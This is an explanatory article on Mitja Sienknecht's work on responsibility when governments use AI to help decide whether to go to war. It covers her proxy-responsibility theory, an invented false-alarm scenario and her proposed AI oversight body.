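# Mitja Sienknecht on AI in Decisions to Go to War

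## Who is Mitja Sienknecht, and where does her work on AI and war come from?

Mitja Sienknecht is a scholar of international relations at European University Viadrina in Frankfurt (Oder). Much of her work concerns responsibility in world politics. Since 2024 she has published four articles on what happens to responsibility when governments use artificial intelligence to help decide whether to go to war. She wrote two alone and two with Maurice Chiodo of the University of Cambridge and Dennis Müller of the University of Cologne. The solo articles develop an idea she calls "proxy responsibility", in which one actor takes responsibility for the decisions of another actor or a machine that cannot bear it. *Institutionalizing proxy responsibility* also proposes an AI oversight body that would make such arrangements possible. The joint articles deal with the people who build AI systems and the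 people who fit them into military and government structures.

Sienknecht came to military AI from peace research, and she studied responsibility before applying the idea to machines. She studied political science at Bielefeld and then peace research and international politics at Tübingen, according to her official biography, European New School's *Dr. Mitja Sienknecht*. Her doctoral thesis, which Viadrina accepted in 2015, examined how international organisations become part of conflicts inside states. From 2017 to 2021 she worked at the WZB, a social science research centre in Berlin, on the diplomacy of rebel groups and on "responsibility relations" (who owes an answer to whom, and for what). She continued the work on responsibility at the University of Münster in 2020 and 2021, and in 2023 published a general theory of responsibility with Antje Vetterlein.

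In 2021–22 Sienknecht was interim professor of European and international politics at Viadrina. In December 2021 she joined SKILL, a project at the university's European New School of Digital Studies, where she coordinates the political science unit with Jürgen Neyer and Sassan Gholiagha. In June 2026 European University Viadrina's *Dr. Mitja Sienknecht* still listed her as SKILL project staff. Her publications there include a 2024 article with Jelena Cupać, "Regulate against the machine", on how the European Union tries to limit the harm AI does to democracy. The article belongs to a different debate from her work on war, but in both she looks to institutions to contain the technology's effects.

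### From the battlefield to the war-room

Most debate about military AI concerns its use in fighting, such as weapons that select their own targets or software like the systems Israel used in Gaza to recommend what to bomb. Toni Erskine, a professor of international politics at the Australian National University (ANU), and Steven E. Miller, who directs the International Security Program at Harvard's Belfer Center, wanted researchers to look earlier, at the decision to go to war. In *Computer says, “war”*, Erskine and Miller (2026) describe this shift as one "from AI on the battlefield to AI in the war-room".

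They use "the resort to force" to mean a state's decision whether and when to start a war or a military intervention, as distinct from how it fights. Philosophers of just war have long distinguished the two as *jus ad bellum* (the justice of going to war) and *jus in bello* (justice in fighting it). Lawyers also separate them. International humanitarian law governs the fighting, while the UN Charter prohibits states from resorting to force, with a few explicit exceptions. The decision-makers also differ, since an officer can approve a target, but starting a war takes a head of government, usually with ministers and intelligence chiefs and sometimes a parliament.

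AI could enter a decision to go to war in two ways. The first is through decision-support systems, which give human decision makers analyses, predictions or recommendations but do not act themselves. Erskine and Miller's example is software for predicting an adversary's military aggression, which the consultancy Rhombus Power has reportedly tested. A president who reads such a forecast still decides whether to order a strike. The second is through automated self-defence, in which a system can respond to a perceived attack without a human decision, and so could start a war. One example would be a program that retaliates against a cyberattack within seconds. The legal scholar Ashley Deeks imagines another, in which two states' underwater drones end up in a fight, partly because one of them cannot interpret a warning shot.

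Automated self-defence raises a hard problem of responsibility, and Erskine and Miller doubt that the problem goes away when a human still decides, because of automation bias, the human tendency to accept computer outputs without enough checking. A leader with minutes to act and a high-confidence forecast on the screen may decide in name only. The two editors think language models make this worse, because people mistake fluent text for considered judgement. They insist that such models only imitate judgement, but the worry doesn't depend on that claim, because a system that was right nearly every time would give a minister even more reason to stop checking it, and the minister could then miss its rare errors.

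People also shape a forecast before it reaches a minister. Developers build the system, somebody installs it, analysts choose what to feed it and officials decide what to pass up. In *Integrators at war*, Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht therefore study all this as a socio-technical system, in which people, organisation, task and technology shape each other. Sienknecht takes the same view in her solo work, where she wants to close a "socio-technical responsibility gap".

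### The project and its two special issues

All four articles came out of one project, "Anticipating the Future of War", which studied how AI and automated systems might affect a state's decision to use force. Erskine led it from the ANU between 2022 and 2025, and the Australian Department of Defence funded it with a grant. Twenty-two researchers took part, including lawyers, philosophers, engineers, a retired Australian general and an officer teaching at the US Army War College. Erskine and Miller convened workshops for them in Canberra in June 2023 and July 2024.

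In July 2024 the group also spent a day presenting draft recommendations to Australian officials. In the August 2025 policy report, *AI, Automated Systems, and Resort-to-Force Decision Making*, Erskine names nine of them: five from the defence department, two from foreign affairs, and one each from the industry and home affairs departments. The officials commented on the drafts, but Erskine notes that the authors alone are responsible for the final text. The meeting gave the group unusually direct access to people who might have to apply its theory of responsibility. Erskine does not say in the report whether any of the officials acted on the advice.

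Erskine and Miller gave the project its frame in the form of four "complications" that they expect to follow AI into decisions on war.

The first complication is that machines displace human judgement, which affects deterrence. A government trying to guess whether a rival will attack assumes it is dealing with people who feel fear, hold back and understand signals. If a machine makes the assessment or the move, that assumption fails, and a crisis can escalate even though nobody wanted it to.

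The second complication is automation bias and the loss of skill that occurs when experts stop exercising their own judgement. Karina Vold, a philosopher in the project, argues that decision-support systems could instead strengthen a commander's reasoning, for instance by narrowing down the options or making up for fatigue.

The third complication is opacity. Other governments and a state's own citizens expect the state to justify going to war, and they may still expect this years later. Britain's official inquiry into the 2003 invasion of Iraq, for example, reported in 2016. A cabinet that had relied on a machine-learning system might be unable to explain its decision or even fully understand it.

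Complication 4 concerns AI's effects on organisations rather than individuals, specifically on chains of command, the flow of information and bureaucratic habits. The editors' view of it has shifted a little. In the abridged policy report that Erskine sent to the UN Secretary-General in 2025, Complication 4 is the likelihood that AI will worsen organisations' existing pathologies. In the August report, AI may degrade or enhance their decision-making.

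Both of Sienknecht's contributions to the policy report, one of them written with Chiodo and Müller, appear under Complication 4. She recommends a change in the structure of the state, and the editors sort articles by main theme, though they concede that most touch more than one complication. Her theory of responsibility could also have fit under Complication 3, with the other work on accountability.

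The project's academic results were published in two special journal issues, both guest-edited by Erskine and Miller. The first appeared in the *Australian Journal of International Affairs* in 2024 and has thirteen articles, including Erskine and Miller's introduction, *AI and the Decision to Go to War*. Sienknecht's solo article in it, "Proxy responsibility", introduces the idea of that name. Her joint article, with Chiodo as first author, is about educating AI developers. The second issue, in *Cambridge Forum on AI: Law and Governance*, has fourteen articles. Its research articles are dated 2025, and its introduction appeared in January 2026. Sienknecht wrote "Institutionalizing proxy responsibility" alone and "Integrators at war" with Müller and Chiodo. Erskine also thanks her for help with the policy report, and both editors thank her for comments on the second introduction.

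The submission to the United Nations responded to General Assembly resolution 79/239 of December 2024, which asked the Secretary-General to collect views on military AI with a focus on "areas other than lethal autonomous weapons systems". Erskine and Miller complain that diplomats had until then dealt almost entirely with weapons. The declaration on responsible military AI that 51 states signed in November 2023 treats military AI as a matter of weapons systems and refers to the law on the conduct of war. A "Blueprint for Action" from a summit in Seoul in September 2024, which 61 states supported, went somewhat further by warning of miscalculation and a lower threshold for conflict. The Secretary-General's report of June 2025 summarizes the project's recommendations, which gives them some recognition but does not make them binding.

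### Does any government use AI this way yet?

Erskine and Miller call the direct use of AI in decisions to go to war "imminent and inevitable". They argue by analogy that courts, hospitals and airlines already rely on AI to support decisions, and that judging threats and predicting consequences is the sort of work people buy such systems to do. They also cite competition, since no state wants to decide more slowly or with less information than its rival. As examples of early use, they mention the Rhombus Power tests and a tool for predicting Taliban attacks that Silicon Valley contractors worked on with US special forces. They add that intelligence agencies use AI to collect and analyse material that eventually reaches leaders.

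Finally, the editors argue that selling AI to the people who deliberate about war has become part of some technology companies' business. In November 2024 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, joined with the data firm Palantir and Amazon's cloud business to offer Claude to US defence and intelligence agencies. Palantir promised that this would "enable officials in their decision-making processes". Meta and OpenAI also made defence agreements at about the same time, and in February 2025 Google dropped its pledge not to build AI for weapons.

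The examples of nascent use are weaker evidence than they first appear. Predicting an enemy's attack provides warning, which falls short of advice on whether to go to war, and the Taliban tool was used in a war that the United States was already fighting. The analogy with hospitals and courts makes it likely that governments will buy such systems, but it gives little indication of how far a president would rely on one. Governments have also publicly ruled out full automation of the gravest decision, the use of nuclear weapons. The United States has pledged to keep a human "in the loop", and Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that people should control the decision. As Erskine and Miller point out, however, such pledges don't restrict decision support, so the human in the loop may be reading little except machine output. The editors call the development inevitable, but in the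 same article they admit that their proposal "remains speculative". "Speculative" seems the safer description of direct use, while indirect use, through intelligence analysis, is already routine.

On 28 February 2026, the United States and Israel began a campaign of air and missile strikes on Iran, and reports that AI had been used in the operation followed within days. Olson (2026), in *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?*, quotes a *Wall Street Journal* report that US Central Command used Claude for "intelligence assessments, target identification and simulating battle scenarios". Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, writes that senior US officials said the Pentagon had relied on the Maven Smart System, a data-fusion and decision-support program, to identify priority targets and help choose the weapons. Craig Jones, who studies the role of military lawyers,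 told Fortune (2026) that AI had vastly shortened the time between identifying a target and destroying it.

All of these uses are targeting and planning, which fall on the battlefield side of the editors' line. The Soufan Center (2026) comes closest to describing a role in the decision to go to war, because it places Claude's work, including battle simulations, in the lead-up to the strikes. A simulation that shows a campaign going well could clearly sway an undecided leader, but it could equally be staff work on a decision already made, and the Soufan Center mentions only operational planning. Deciding when to attack is also part of the resort to force. The headline of The Algemeiner's *Israel and US Used Anthropic’s Claude and CIA Intelligence* (2026) credits Claude with a part in timing the opening strike, which planners moved to coincide with a meeting of senior Iranian officials. But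 the article lists only the same three uses of Claude as the *Journal*, and none of them is choosing the time of the strike. Similarly, George Washington University's *Media Tip Sheet* (2026) says Claude was used in the American raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, but does not mention a role in the decision to launch it.

There is no documented case from 2026 of an AI system helping a government decide whether to start hostilities. This is weaker evidence of absence than it would be in most fields, because leaders deliberate about war in secret. Central Command would not even comment on which systems it had used in the strikes. The Iran war does support the editors' point about dependence. Hours before the attack, President Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude after a dispute with Anthropic, but the military used it anyway. Olson reports that the Pentagon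 would need months to remove it from its systems. Scrutiny has remained on AI's use on the battlefield. *Questions for Congress* (Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn, 2026), a list drawn up in November of what legislators should ask the Defense Department about AI, is about targeting and the protection of civilians.

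## Who is responsible when an AI system shapes a decision to go to war?

If a government started a war because a machine had misread its neighbour, the victims would want to know whom to blame, and several people could each say with some truth that the mistake was not theirs. A responsibility gap is a situation of this kind, in which a wrong has occurred but there is nobody whom others can fittingly hold responsible for it. Andreas Matthias gave the gap its name in 2004, in an article on machines that learn, and in 2007 Robert Sparrow raised the problem for autonomous weapons. Sienknecht (2024) raises it for the decision to go to war. Her argument has four steps:

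1. It is ethically unacceptable for lethal violence to occur without a responsible subject to blame for any wrongdoing.
2. An AI system is not a moral agent, so nobody can fittingly blame the system.
3. AI systems are opaque and many people contribute to what they produce, so nobody can attribute the machine's decision to any one person either.
4. Anyone who wants to assign responsibility must therefore look for it in the structures around the machine.

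A government could apologise, pay compensation and cancel the software contract without anyone having deserved blame, so these steps alone would not satisfy the demand for somebody to blame. That demand applies only to wrongdoing, however, and may not cover an attack that was a reasonable mistake.

A moral agent is someone or something that can understand and weigh moral reasons, and so can deserve blame. Most adults are moral agents, but small children are not. Erskine agrees with Sienknecht that today's machines aren't either, but she worries about people who think they are. In their summary of her argument, Erskine and Miller write that mistaking AI tools for responsible agents makes starting a war seem more permissible. A minister who avoids this mistake could still face Sienknecht's problem, which is that even a careful search may find nobody to blame.

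Sienknecht is clearest in the later article, which names opacity and the problem of many hands as reasons why no single individual can bear responsibility for a machine's decision. The problem of many hands is the difficulty of holding any one person responsible for an outcome to which many contributed. Dennis Thompson described it in 1980 in relation to public officials. Opacity is a separate obstacle, since it would remain even if a single programmer had built the whole system.

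Sienknecht looks for layers of responsibility among the actors in the "political, military, and economic system" in which the machine operates. The political layer would naturally include heads of government, ministers and parliaments. The military layer would include commanders and intelligence analysts, and the economic layer would include the companies that build and sell the software. A proxy relation then links the machine's output to someone in these layers.

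### Responsibility as a relation

The proposal draws on a general theory from Sienknecht and Vetterlein's *Conceptualizing responsibility in world politics* (2023), published in the journal *International Theory*. The theory treats responsibility as a relation between three parties. A subject is responsible to an object (whoever the act affects) for the consequences of acting or failing to act, and an authority supplies the standard. In a criminal trial, the subject is the accused, the object is the victim and the authority is the law. The accused has to justify the act, and the court can impose a punishment.

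This triangle is seldom complete in world politics. When one of the parties is missing, governments, companies and campaigners argue about who ought to be responsible and why. Sienknecht and Vetterlein sort these situations by whether there are settled rules and whether the relationships between those involved are clear.

| Type of responsibility | Settled rules? | Clear relations? | Typical gap | Principle for assigning responsibility |
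|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obligatory | Yes | Yes | Nobody enforces the rules | Contribution: who caused the harm? |
| Prescribed | Yes | No | Actors dispute whose job it is | Capacity: who is able to put it right? |
| Structural | No | Yes | There are no rules to apply | Benefit: who gained from the injustice? |
| Discursive | No | No | Nobody yet knows who owes what | Connection: who has links to the harm? |

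They give AI as an example of discursive responsibility, since the technology is new and the user, the producer, the state or an international organisation might each have to answer for it. But a war begun on AI advice could also be a case of obligatory responsibility, which they illustrate with Russia's invasion of Ukraine, where the rule is settled and the culprit is obvious. An unlawful attack based on bad machine advice would break the same rule, and everyone would know which state had launched it. It would be less clear which of the officials and contractors involved in the advice should answer for it, so responsibility within the state could still be discursive.

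When a machine is the actor, there are still victims and the law still applies, but the relation breaks down between the subject, who bears responsibility, and the authority that holds the subject to account. A language model can produce a justification, but it has no duty to give one, and a court cannot punish it. The proxy therefore takes the machine's place as the subject.

The older theory is an awkward foundation for this. Sienknecht and Vetterlein wanted to move away from searching for a guilty party, which they thought had produced stalemate over climate change. They observe that the principle of benefit identifies duties without blaming anyone for causing the harm, which is an advantage if the aim is to act on emissions. But Sienknecht begins the 2024 article by demanding a subject to blame, and a software company that profited from a bad forecast may owe the victims a great deal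 without having done anything blameworthy.

### A false alarm

In an invented case, Northland buys a system that searches satellite images, radio traffic and rail movements for signs that its neighbour, Southland, is preparing to attack. In tests, the system flagged 95 per cent of the troop build-ups that preceded real attacks and wrongly flagged 5 per cent of the others. Southland then masses troops near the border for an exercise. The system raises an alert, Northland's leaders strike first, and several hundred people die before anyone realises that no attack was coming.

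The alert was much weaker evidence than it sounded. If one build-up in fifty precedes an attack, then 20 out of 1,000 do, and the system catches 19 of them. It also wrongly flags 49 of the other 980, so only 19 of its 68 alerts, or 28 per cent, are correct.

The developer knew the test results and knew that the training data included few exercises on this scale. She did not know how often build-ups lead to war, and after delivery she controlled only the updates. The analyst knew from long experience that most build-ups are exercises. He chose which data to feed the system and could attach a warning to its output, but he could not see why it had flagged this build-up. The defence minister saw a red alert and a note that the system was 95 per cent accurate. She had the authority to order the strike and could have asked for a second opinion, but she believed she had only hours. Northland as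 a state had both figures needed to calculate the 28 per cent, one in a contractor's report and the other in an intelligence archive. It also controlled the purchase, the rules for acting on an alert and the time allowed for checking.

Each of the three people can say that another is responsible. The developer never told anyone to start a war, the analyst passed on what the system produced, and the minister relied on her experts.

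Northland could have prevented this if, before any crisis, it had made its head of analysis responsible for interpreting alerts. That person would have had to get the error rates from the developer, combine them with the record of past build-ups and tell the minister that the alarm was probably false. A head of analysis who failed to do this would have been to blame.

Now suppose that Northland lets the system launch missiles as soon as it raises an alert. No analyst or minister will make a judgement at that moment, so people have to make the necessary judgements beforehand, and someone has to answer for each one. Somebody sets the confidence level at which the system fires, somebody tests it against exercises, another person decides to switch it on during a crisis, and another watches it and can stop it. This is a plausible reading of Sienknecht's claim that the web of proxy relations must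 become denser as machines become more autonomous.

Holding more people responsible could worsen the problem of many hands. Sienknecht could reply that having many people involved prevents blame when nobody has defined their duties, and that a network of clearly defined duties is different. That seems right, but somebody would also have to make sure the duties connected. Northland's developer and analyst could both have done their jobs perfectly without anyone putting the two figures together.

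A system's autonomy may also be a poor guide to how dense the web needs to be. *Countering the Humans vs AWS Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025), which is about targeting, argues that decision-support systems and autonomous weapons work similarly up to the application of force. If automation bias leads a minister to follow every alert, she needs about as dense a web around her as a system that fires by itself.

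### Is there a gap to fill?

Philosophers had already proposed several ways of closing or bridging the responsibility gap when Oimann (2022) mapped the debate about autonomous weapons in *The Responsibility Gap and LAWS*. Others deny that the gap exists. Wood (2024), in *Reply to Collective Responsibility and Artificial Intelligence*, argues that in almost all cases one or more humans will be obviously responsible for deploying a military system and for everything that follows. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025) likewise argues that autonomous AI does not cause a gap.

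*The Start Button Problem* (2025) gives a fuller reply to Matthias and Sparrow, who had argued that commanders can't be blamed for what a system does if they can't control or foresee it. The paper argues that an AI system has none of the characteristics of agency that living organisms have, so the human still controls it, even if less directly than an ordinary tool. Somebody had to press the start button for the harm to happen, and that person's choice was "the last relevant will" behind it.

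This argument is stronger for Northland than for the weapons its proponents had in mind, because the minister read the alert and ordered the strike herself, rather than only starting a machine. But she believed an attack was coming. If that belief was reasonable, many people would excuse her, and if it was careless, they would want to know how much of the carelessness was hers. Pointing to the person who gave the order doesn't settle how much she is to blame. Sienknecht can reply that she defines proxy responsibility as concerning the machine's part in the decision, and that the minister's responsibility for the strike leaves open who answers for the false reading. This reply is even stronger for automated self-defence, since the person who pressed the start button may have left office years before.

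The sceptics have a point about how leaders might use the idea of a responsibility gap. Erskine and Miller worry that treating AI as an agent lets political and military leaders "off the moral hook", and a minister could cite the gap as an excuse.

A critic could also accept that responsibility gaps arise but doubt that they matter. Human analysts misread foreign armies too, sometimes without negligence, and governments still employ them. If Northland's staff had made the same mistake with maps and binoculars, there might have been nobody to blame either. Sienknecht answers that violence with nobody to blame is unacceptable, but this only restates the claim the critic disputes. She could add that an inquiry can question a human analyst about what went wrong, and that one faulty program may repeat its error in every crisis. *Bad, mad, and cooked* (2022), a study of moral responsibility in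 military teams of humans and AI, offers a more political reason for concern. It warns that if people in warfare begin to avoid responsibility, "the connective tissue of war as a political act begins to fray".

### Why not blame the state?

Erskine has long argued that institutions can be moral agents. Sienknecht and Vetterlein adopt her criteria, under which an organisation qualifies if it is something more than its current members, has a settled way of reaching decisions, lasts over time and regards itself as a single body. Northland meets all four. If it is a moral agent, it can be blamed for the war, whether or not anyone can find a guilty individual.

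Sienknecht can hardly reject this, since her theory with Vetterlein allows for corporate responsibility. But her later article aims to make it possible to attribute proxy responsibility to individuals, which suggests that she doesn't think blaming the state is enough. Economic sanctions on Northland, for example, would hurt people who had no say in the strike, while the officials who had mishandled the alert might keep their jobs. Erskine's recent work with Jenny Davis provides another reason not to rely on blaming the state alone. As Erskine and Miller summarise it, AI systems embedded in a state could reduce its capacity to learn as an institution, and so make it less responsive to censure from outside.

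International law already holds a state responsible for every internationally wrongful act it commits, including acts that involve AI (Alternatives Humanitaires, 2026). It is less clear whether an honest mistake about an impending attack counts as wrongful. Deeks examines this question through three scenarios in which an autonomous system starts a war in error: the "Flawed System", the "Poisoned System" and the "Competitive AI System". She finds that the law gives very little guidance on how much care a state must take, and tentatively concludes that the state must act in good faith and in an objectively reasonable way. She does not address criminal law, under which a court could try individual leaders for aggression.

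Under Deeks's test, Northland would have to show that it was reasonable to strike on an alert that was probably false, when it had the figures to work this out. According to *Artificial Intelligence, Causation and State Responsibility in Cyberspace* (2026), the law on the use of force is moving from intentions to effects, and AI reinforces this trend because opaque systems make states of mind difficult to determine. On this stricter view, Northland's sincere belief that it was about to be attacked would count for little.

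Sienknecht could answer that a state's legal liability does not identify anyone inside it who deserves moral blame. But Deeks's standard and proxy responsibility might also support each other. A state that had someone check its alerts, and could prove it, would have better evidence that it acted reasonably. The danger is that a government might set up the checks mainly to have that evidence.

### What does taking responsibility achieve?

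The philosopher David Enoch has described something close to what a proxy would do. He argues that people can, and sometimes ought to, take responsibility for things on the edge of their own agency, such as harm their child has caused. This is a little like making a promise, because a person acquires an obligation by undertaking it. Someone who takes responsibility in this way may owe the victims an explanation or an apology without having been at fault. *Can we bridge AI's responsibility gap at will?* asks whether people could take responsibility for harm caused by AI simply by performing a speech act.

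Suppose that Northland's head of analysis had formally agreed to answer for the alerts, and then signed this one without looking at the error rates. Blame would be fitting, because a failure that had been nobody's job to prevent would now be one person's negligence. But suppose instead that the head of analysis had checked everything and the evidence had pointed to an attack, when Southland was only holding an exercise. The head of analysis could explain what happened, apologise and resign. Blaming this person for the deaths would be scapegoating, because agreeing to answer for a mistake doesn't make someone guilty of it.

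Sienknecht could respond that when everyone has been careful, the attack is a tragedy but not a wrong, so there is no gap. That would keep her demand for somebody to blame, but it concedes much of the sceptics' case. Or she could settle for less than blame and require only that someone explain the decision and bear some of the consequences. The second response is more convincing. It fits Erskine and Miller's description of her proposal as a pragmatic means of attributing responsibility for machine actions to humans, and it fits better with the theory she developed with Vetterlein. However, she would have to weaken her opening premise.

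Better explanations of how AI systems reach their outputs would solve only part of the problem. An analyst who could see that the system had mistaken field kitchens for field hospitals could no longer plead ignorance, so there would be more blame to assign. But Northland missed the 28 per cent because two people in different organisations each had one of the figures, and no advance in explaining neural networks would have brought the figures together. Sienknecht can still rely on the problem of many hands, because she names it alongside opacity and her argument needs only one of them.

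Opacity may be the weaker support in any case, because Sarah Logan, another contributor to the project, argues for apportioning accountability without making machine learning transparent. According to Erskine and Miller, she adapts the rules of evidence in international criminal law for cases where there are no internal records of a decision and no certainty about how it was made. If this works, an inquiry into Northland's war could reach findings about individuals without learning why the system raised the alert.

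Explanations would also make it harder for a leader to ignore a machine that was right. In *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare*, Filler (2026) argues that a commander who refuses to use AI where it could reasonably reduce civilian harm or protect friendly forces may also have dirty hands. By the same reasoning, a minister who dismissed a clear and well-supported warning would have to answer for dismissing it if the country was then attacked.

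## Would an AI oversight body make someone answerable?

Northland's head of analysis could answer for the alerts only if somebody had given that person the job, the error rates and a way to reach the minister. In *Institutionalizing proxy responsibility*, Sienknecht proposes an institution that could arrange this, an AI oversight body built into a state's process for deciding whether to use force.

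Sienknecht first called the oversight body an "AI department", in *Proxy Responsibility for AI-based Decisions in the Resort-to-Force* (2025), the abstract of a talk for the British International Studies Association's June conference. Her brief in Erskine's policy report uses both names. She seems to want the body to do some work of its own, as a department does, and also to oversee the work of others. She wants an institution because several institutions usually make and shape a decision on force, so fixing one official or one program would not be enough.

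### The design

Sienknecht's abstract proposes to "compartmentalize" the decision and then set up a department that connects the institutions involved. She appears to mean dividing the decision into stages so that someone can answer for the machine's part in each. Intelligence agencies use compartments for a different purpose, to stop people learning what their colleagues know.

Müller and colleagues distinguish three levels at which AI might contribute, and these would be a natural place to draw the lines. At the lowest, a system spots enemy vehicles in an image, which junior staff would otherwise do. In the middle, it finds patterns in an enemy's movements or communications, which is work for trained analysts. At the top, it does the job of senior analysts, setting out likely scenarios and perhaps recommending a response. Catching a miscount of tanks takes different people from catching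 a misjudgment of a rival cabinet.

Division alone would have made things worse in Northland, because its developer and analyst were already too far apart. The body therefore has to reconnect the stages. In her brief, Sienknecht places it "at the nexus of the political, military, legal, and economic systems" (the legal system is an addition to her 2024 list). She wants it "horizontally integrated" into the military, which suggests a unit alongside the existing ones rather than above them, with strong links to the other three systems. Its members would include experts in law, ethics, technology and civil society, as well as developers, decision-makers and integrators (the people who fit an AI system into existing structures). They would advise every group involved in the decision on both ethical and technical questions.

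She also describes the body as a mechanism for democratic oversight, which is an odd description of a unit inside the military. She does not specify in her brief who would appoint the members or whether a parliament would see their work. The developers and decision-makers among them would also have a conflict of interest, because they would be judging their own systems and decisions. But Northland needed this mixed membership most, because it would have brought the developer and the analyst together.

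The brief's other main recommendation is an international ban on fully autonomous weapons with no human in the loop. A ban would remove some cases in which the oversight body would have nobody to advise at the moment of firing. It might not cover a program that retaliates against a cyberattack, since governments could deny that such a program is a weapon.

### Why not leave it to public debate?

Sienknecht doubts that parliaments, journalists and campaigners will scrutinise decision-support systems as they already do autonomous weapons. As Erskine and Miller report her argument, these systems are less visible than autonomous weapons, which keeps them out of public debate. They are also dual-use, meaning that the same technology has civilian and military applications, so they attract less scrutiny during development. For example, a language model that summarises reports for a defence ministry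 may well be the same one that summarises claims for an insurer, so it is less likely to alarm people than a missile that picks its own target.

Erskine and Miller add that people do not see strategic software as part of the "kill chain", the steps that lead to an attack on a target, even though its forecasts could help start the war in which those attacks take place.

SIPRI (2025), the peace research institute in Stockholm, gives this argument some support. It finds that military decision-support systems raise issues that are missing or under-explored in the talks on autonomous weapons, and recommends that states consider whether they need a separate multilateral process. The Iran war seems a weak counterexample. Claude is a dual-use system and its military role made headlines within days, but that coverage followed the strikes and dealt with targeting and planning. Advice on whether to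 attack at all may never produce an event for reporters to investigate, particularly if the leader decides not to attack.

So there is a good case for having somebody inside government examine a system when it becomes part of the decision. But that doesn't mean an internal body would be independent enough to take the public's place.

### Northland with an oversight body

The body would have been most useful in Northland months before the crisis. It could have calculated that only 28 per cent of alerts would be correct, put that figure on each alert and named the person who had to interpret it.

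The developer's test results might have been difficult to get. Deeks recommends in her brief that defence departments write contracts giving them a clear view of a system's data, training and limitations. Without such a contract, the developer's employer could have refused to share the results. Logan found a similar difficulty with language models. Commercial companies dominate the collection of training data and have little incentive to cooperate with intelligence agencies, so the agencies cannot easily check what they buy.

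On the day of the alert, an official from the oversight body would have told the minister that about seven in ten such alarms were false and that the training data included few exercises this large. She could still have ordered the strike, but she could not have claimed afterwards that she had thought the system was 95 per cent accurate.

Northland's war is unusual in that everyone eventually learned that no attack was coming. Müller and colleagues point out that a pre-emptive strike based on an AI's reading of troop movements is "near-impossible to falsify", because nobody can know what the other side would have done. Most governments in Northland's position could always insist that they had prevented an invasion. An inquiry would then have to judge the decision by the evidence available at the time, and the oversight body's records would be the best source of that evidence.

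### Can an adviser deserve the blame?

It is unclear whom the body is supposed to make answerable. Its members might themselves be the proxies who take responsibility for the machine's output, or they might only put other officials in a position to do so. Sienknecht claims that the body creates the "preconditions" for attributing responsibility to individuals, which favours the second reading but does not rule out the first.

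If the members are the proxies, they need enough control to deserve blame. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) sets out what makes a person an effective overseer of an AI system:

- causal power over the system and its effects
- access to the relevant facts
- control over their own actions
- intentions that fit the role

According to the paper, the first three conditions together are sufficient for moral responsibility. An adviser who has the error rates knows the facts and presumably has self-control, but may lack causal power because a minister can ignore advice.

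However, an adviser does control the advice, and proxy responsibility covers only the machine's part in the decision. If the alert could reach the minister only with an assessment from the oversight body attached, the body's members could fairly answer for how she understood it. They would lose even that control if the raw alert also appeared on her own screen.

The proposal is stronger if the proxies are the officials who already hold power. If an oversight body told Northland's minister the odds, she would lose her excuse and remain responsible. This also fits Erskine's own recommendation that governments state that political and military leaders, and the relevant executive and legislative bodies, remain responsible for decisions on force, whatever a machine advises. Filler also wants the full moral burden to stay with the humans who decide on force.

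Some systems may be impossible to oversee properly, and good advice won't help much with those. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) treats the overseer's role as a forward-looking duty. Overseers don't fulfil it through "oversight theatre", which means going through the motions of setting agendas and keeping logs. If nobody can make a system properly overseeable, the duty is to hold off deploying it, which an advisory body could only recommend.

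Two engineers in the project, Zena Assaad and Elizabeth Williams, suggest an independent regulator instead. It would make sure that experts assessed the risks of decision-support systems and that governments acted on the findings. They think the controls on nuclear technology might be a starting point. Sienknecht could give her oversight body one power from this model, the power to refuse to clear a system for use. Its members would then have real control over the system without having a vote on whether to go to war.

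### The moral crumple zone

Sienknecht concedes in her conference abstract that "a substitute is never as good as the original", so she set out to discuss the risks of an institutional response and possible safeguards. Scapegoating is an obvious risk. The researcher Madeleine Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for the position in an organisation that absorbs the blame when an automated system fails, much as the front of a car absorbs the force of a crash. An ethicist who sat on Northland's oversight body and had signed a form about the alert would fit the description well, since the minister, unlike the ethicist, has a press office to help deflect blame.

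An extension of Elish's idea, published on AIhub, is especially worrying here. It holds that people in the crumple zone also prevent most failures by correcting the AI's errors, and that the AI gets the credit for the resulting reliability. Suppose the body had talked Northland's ministers out of acting on 48 of the system's 49 false alarms. There would have been no wars to investigate, the software would have looked dependable, and the public would have heard of the body only when it failed to stop ministers from acting on the remaining one.

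An adviser's best protection would be a written record of what the body advised, who disagreed and what the minister did next. An adviser who had warned the minister could then prove it. The record would also serve Sienknecht's purpose, because it would identify an adviser who had wrongly approved the alert. But it would be of little use if nobody outside the ministry could read it.

### Secrecy and speed

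Secrecy is a smaller obstacle than it may seem, because democracies already have oversight bodies that receive classified operational material, as *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026) points out. The same paper explains that records alone are not enough, because international law can hold a state responsible for authorising an attack without requiring anyone to show the authorisation to a legislature, an independent body or the public. Sienknecht's oversight body could therefore keep thorough records that only the military ever read. A duty to send those records to a parliamentary committee with security clearance would fix much of this problem and make the claim of democratic oversight more believable. The oversight body's civil society members would still have to keep what they saw secret.

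Time is a harder problem, because a panel of lawyers, ethicists and engineers cannot deliberate properly in two hours and might not even be able to assemble. The panel can do much of its work earlier, as the 28 per cent figure shows, and one official on duty could explain it in a minute. The difficulty comes with an alert unlike anything the panel had prepared for, when the machine is also most likely to be wrong.

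Osonde Osoba, another contributor to the project, describes a hypothetical case in which procedures for responsible AI weaken deterrence by slowing a state's response. How serious this is depends on what the state is deciding. If missiles are already in the air, delay could be disastrous, and a rival who expected it might be tempted to attack. But a government considering a first strike based on ambiguous evidence may need a few hours' delay. Neil Renic, who studies the ethics of war, argues for keeping some "slack" in these decisions so that people can improvise when the algorithms fail. He also suggests using virtual reality exercises to find the speed at which officials can no longer reason about a decision or override the system. The oversight body could sensibly run these exercises.

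In automated self-defence, the body could do nothing during the crisis. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* warns that the time between authorising such a system and its attack lets a commander deny knowing what it did. A record of who approved the settings, and on what evidence, would make that denial harder.

### Could leaders hide behind it?

A minister who wanted a war could point to the body's approval as easily as to the machine's forecast. That excuse might even be more persuasive, because the approval would come from respected, qualified people.

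Officials lower down might also become less careful. Erskine and Davis warn that states could build automation bias into their procedures, for instance by allowing less time for checks that everyone now sees as redundant. A thorough oversight body could unintentionally encourage this if analysts assumed it would catch whatever they missed.

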